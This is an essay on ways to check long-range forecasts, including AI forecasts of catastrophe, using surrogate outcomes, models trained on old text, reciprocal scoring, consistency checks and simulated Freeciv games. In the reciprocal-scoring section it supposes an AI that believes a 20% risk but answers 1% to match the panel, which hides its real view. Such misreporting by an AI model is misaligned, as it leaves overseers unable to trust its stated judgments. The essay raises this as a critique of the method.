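Surrogates can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, only in patients whose extra beats a drug had already been shown to suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. An expert who had correctly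 predicted fewer extra beats would have been wrong to infer fewer deaths.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, which the surrogate did not capture. A surrogate is therefore safest when earlier trials of similar treatments measured both it and the final outcome, and the treatments that improved one also improved the other. When an AI recommends a new kind of treatment, doctors do not have that evidence.

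Signposts for a distant event are weaker evidence still, because no earlier trials show how they relate to it. The two sides have to estimate the link themselves, as in the dispute over AI catastrophe.

### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before 1997 could answer Tetlock's 25-year questions today, and researchers could immediately score it and compare it with the people who answered in 1997. Because Tetlock wrote the questions at the time, nobody could have chosen them with the outcomes in mind, which is a risk when people write questions about the past.

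In 2025 the economist Asaf Manela and colleagues released a series of small models, each trained only on text from before a given year, starting with 1999. They were about as useful as a much larger modern model for predicting the next day's share returns from news. This suggests that having later events in its training data gave the modern model little advantage, but the result doesn't show how well such models would forecast decades ahead.

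Training a model only on old text has two main weaknesses. Later information can still get into the training data because old text is easy to misdate. A scanned book, for example, may have a modern preface. There is also much less old text, so the model will be weaker than the current systems whose forecasts people want to use. People would then have to assume that a good result for the weaker model also applies to those very different systems.

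### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring does not need the outcome. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and honest, they should do best by working out the right answer themselves.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested whether forecasts can be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters instead of real outcomes. They had 1,284 people forecast things like temperatures and oil prices less than a month ahead, and randomly assigned them to be scored on the outcomes, on their closeness to the panel, or not at all. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the unscored group by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. On a second measure,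 which used the whole range of each forecast, the people scored against the panel did slightly worse than those scored on outcomes.

The superforecasters on the panel knew their own forecasts would be scored against the real outcomes. Neither group would have that incentive on a question about 2100, so the forecasters could all settle on an obvious number, or ignore something they know because the other group probably doesn't know it.

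Forecasters who agree can share the same mistake. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two separate teams of proven forecasters how various policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams' rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median forecast for deaths that year was 280,000, and the true figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September.

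Reciprocal scoring is especially unsuitable for a disagreement between AI and experts. Suppose an AI puts a risk at 20% but expects the superforecasters to say 1%. If its score depends on matching them, it should answer 1%, and the record won't show the disagreement. The method may make each side's forecasts more careful, but it can't show which side is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend it for catastrophic risks. They argue that the expected number of lives saved would be very large even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

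### Checking forecasts for contradictions

A forecaster who gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning must be wrong about at least one, and nobody has to wait for the election to know it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such a contradiction by the profit that a trader could be certain of making from it. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

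−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, as do 95% and 15%, but the first pair gives 0.010 and the second gives 0.030. The measure is larger for the same excess when the probabilities are near the ends of the scale.

Models whose forecasts contradicted each other less also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between contradictions and Brier scores was 0.85 on one set of questions and 0.49 on another, where contradiction was measured differently. It was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, while other checks revealed little about accuracy.

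Removing contradictions from a model's forecasts does not necessarily make them accurate, despite the correlation. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to agree with one another, the model did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Once developers train a model to pass the checks, passing them is no longer good evidence of skill.

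Long-range forecasts can also be checked for consistency. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates by less than this, and the proliferation specialists, who were also more accurate, came closest. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on events due to resolve by 2028, which should show whether consistency predicts accuracy several years ahead. But consistency cannot settle a dispute when both sides are consistent, and someone can estimate the chance of AI catastrophe at either 0.12% or 20% without contradiction.

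### Simulated worlds and conditional questions

A computer game can be played forward in minutes to check a long-range forecast. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) let computer players play Freeciv for 60 turns, froze the game and gave AI models a written report on it. The models answered questions about turns 90 to 270, and the researchers then resumed the game to get the answers. Disasters are common enough in these games to study. On the most distant forecasts, about half of the treasuries ended up below levels that the models had given them only a 10% chance of falling below.

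Success in the game is some evidence of success elsewhere. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in Freeciv and scores on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions was 0.63 for Freeciv forecasts 30 turns ahead, but only 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210. The 4,655 yes-or-no Freeciv questions came from just 11 games, so, like hurricane forecasts from a few storms, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

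The game has not yet provided a comparison with experts. Lee and colleagues tried 24 questions on ten members of the public. Their combined forecasts were no better than giving every possible answer equal probability. The players in the game also follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to people who adapt.

The game's main advantage is that researchers can reload it, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Conditional questions about the real world are hard to score because the condition often never comes true, and the answers are easy to misread. Governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster could sensibly predict more deaths if there is a mask order while believing that masks save lives. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, found that Claude Opus 5 had relied on this kind of correlation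 in a forecast meant to guide a decision.

Alexander reports that the AI systems that did badly on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test seemed not to have fully grasped the idea. The newer Freeciv results, from June 2026, are mixed. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic in one test and gave it 500 gold in another. On average, each of the nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change than it would have by ignoring it.

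A separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. When the condition was a real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The altered games may have been harder to predict, which would explain part of the difference. Anthropic has since replaced that model. People at the Institute expect AI to improve gradually on such questions, and in November 2026 they were working on a benchmark that should measure this better within a few months.
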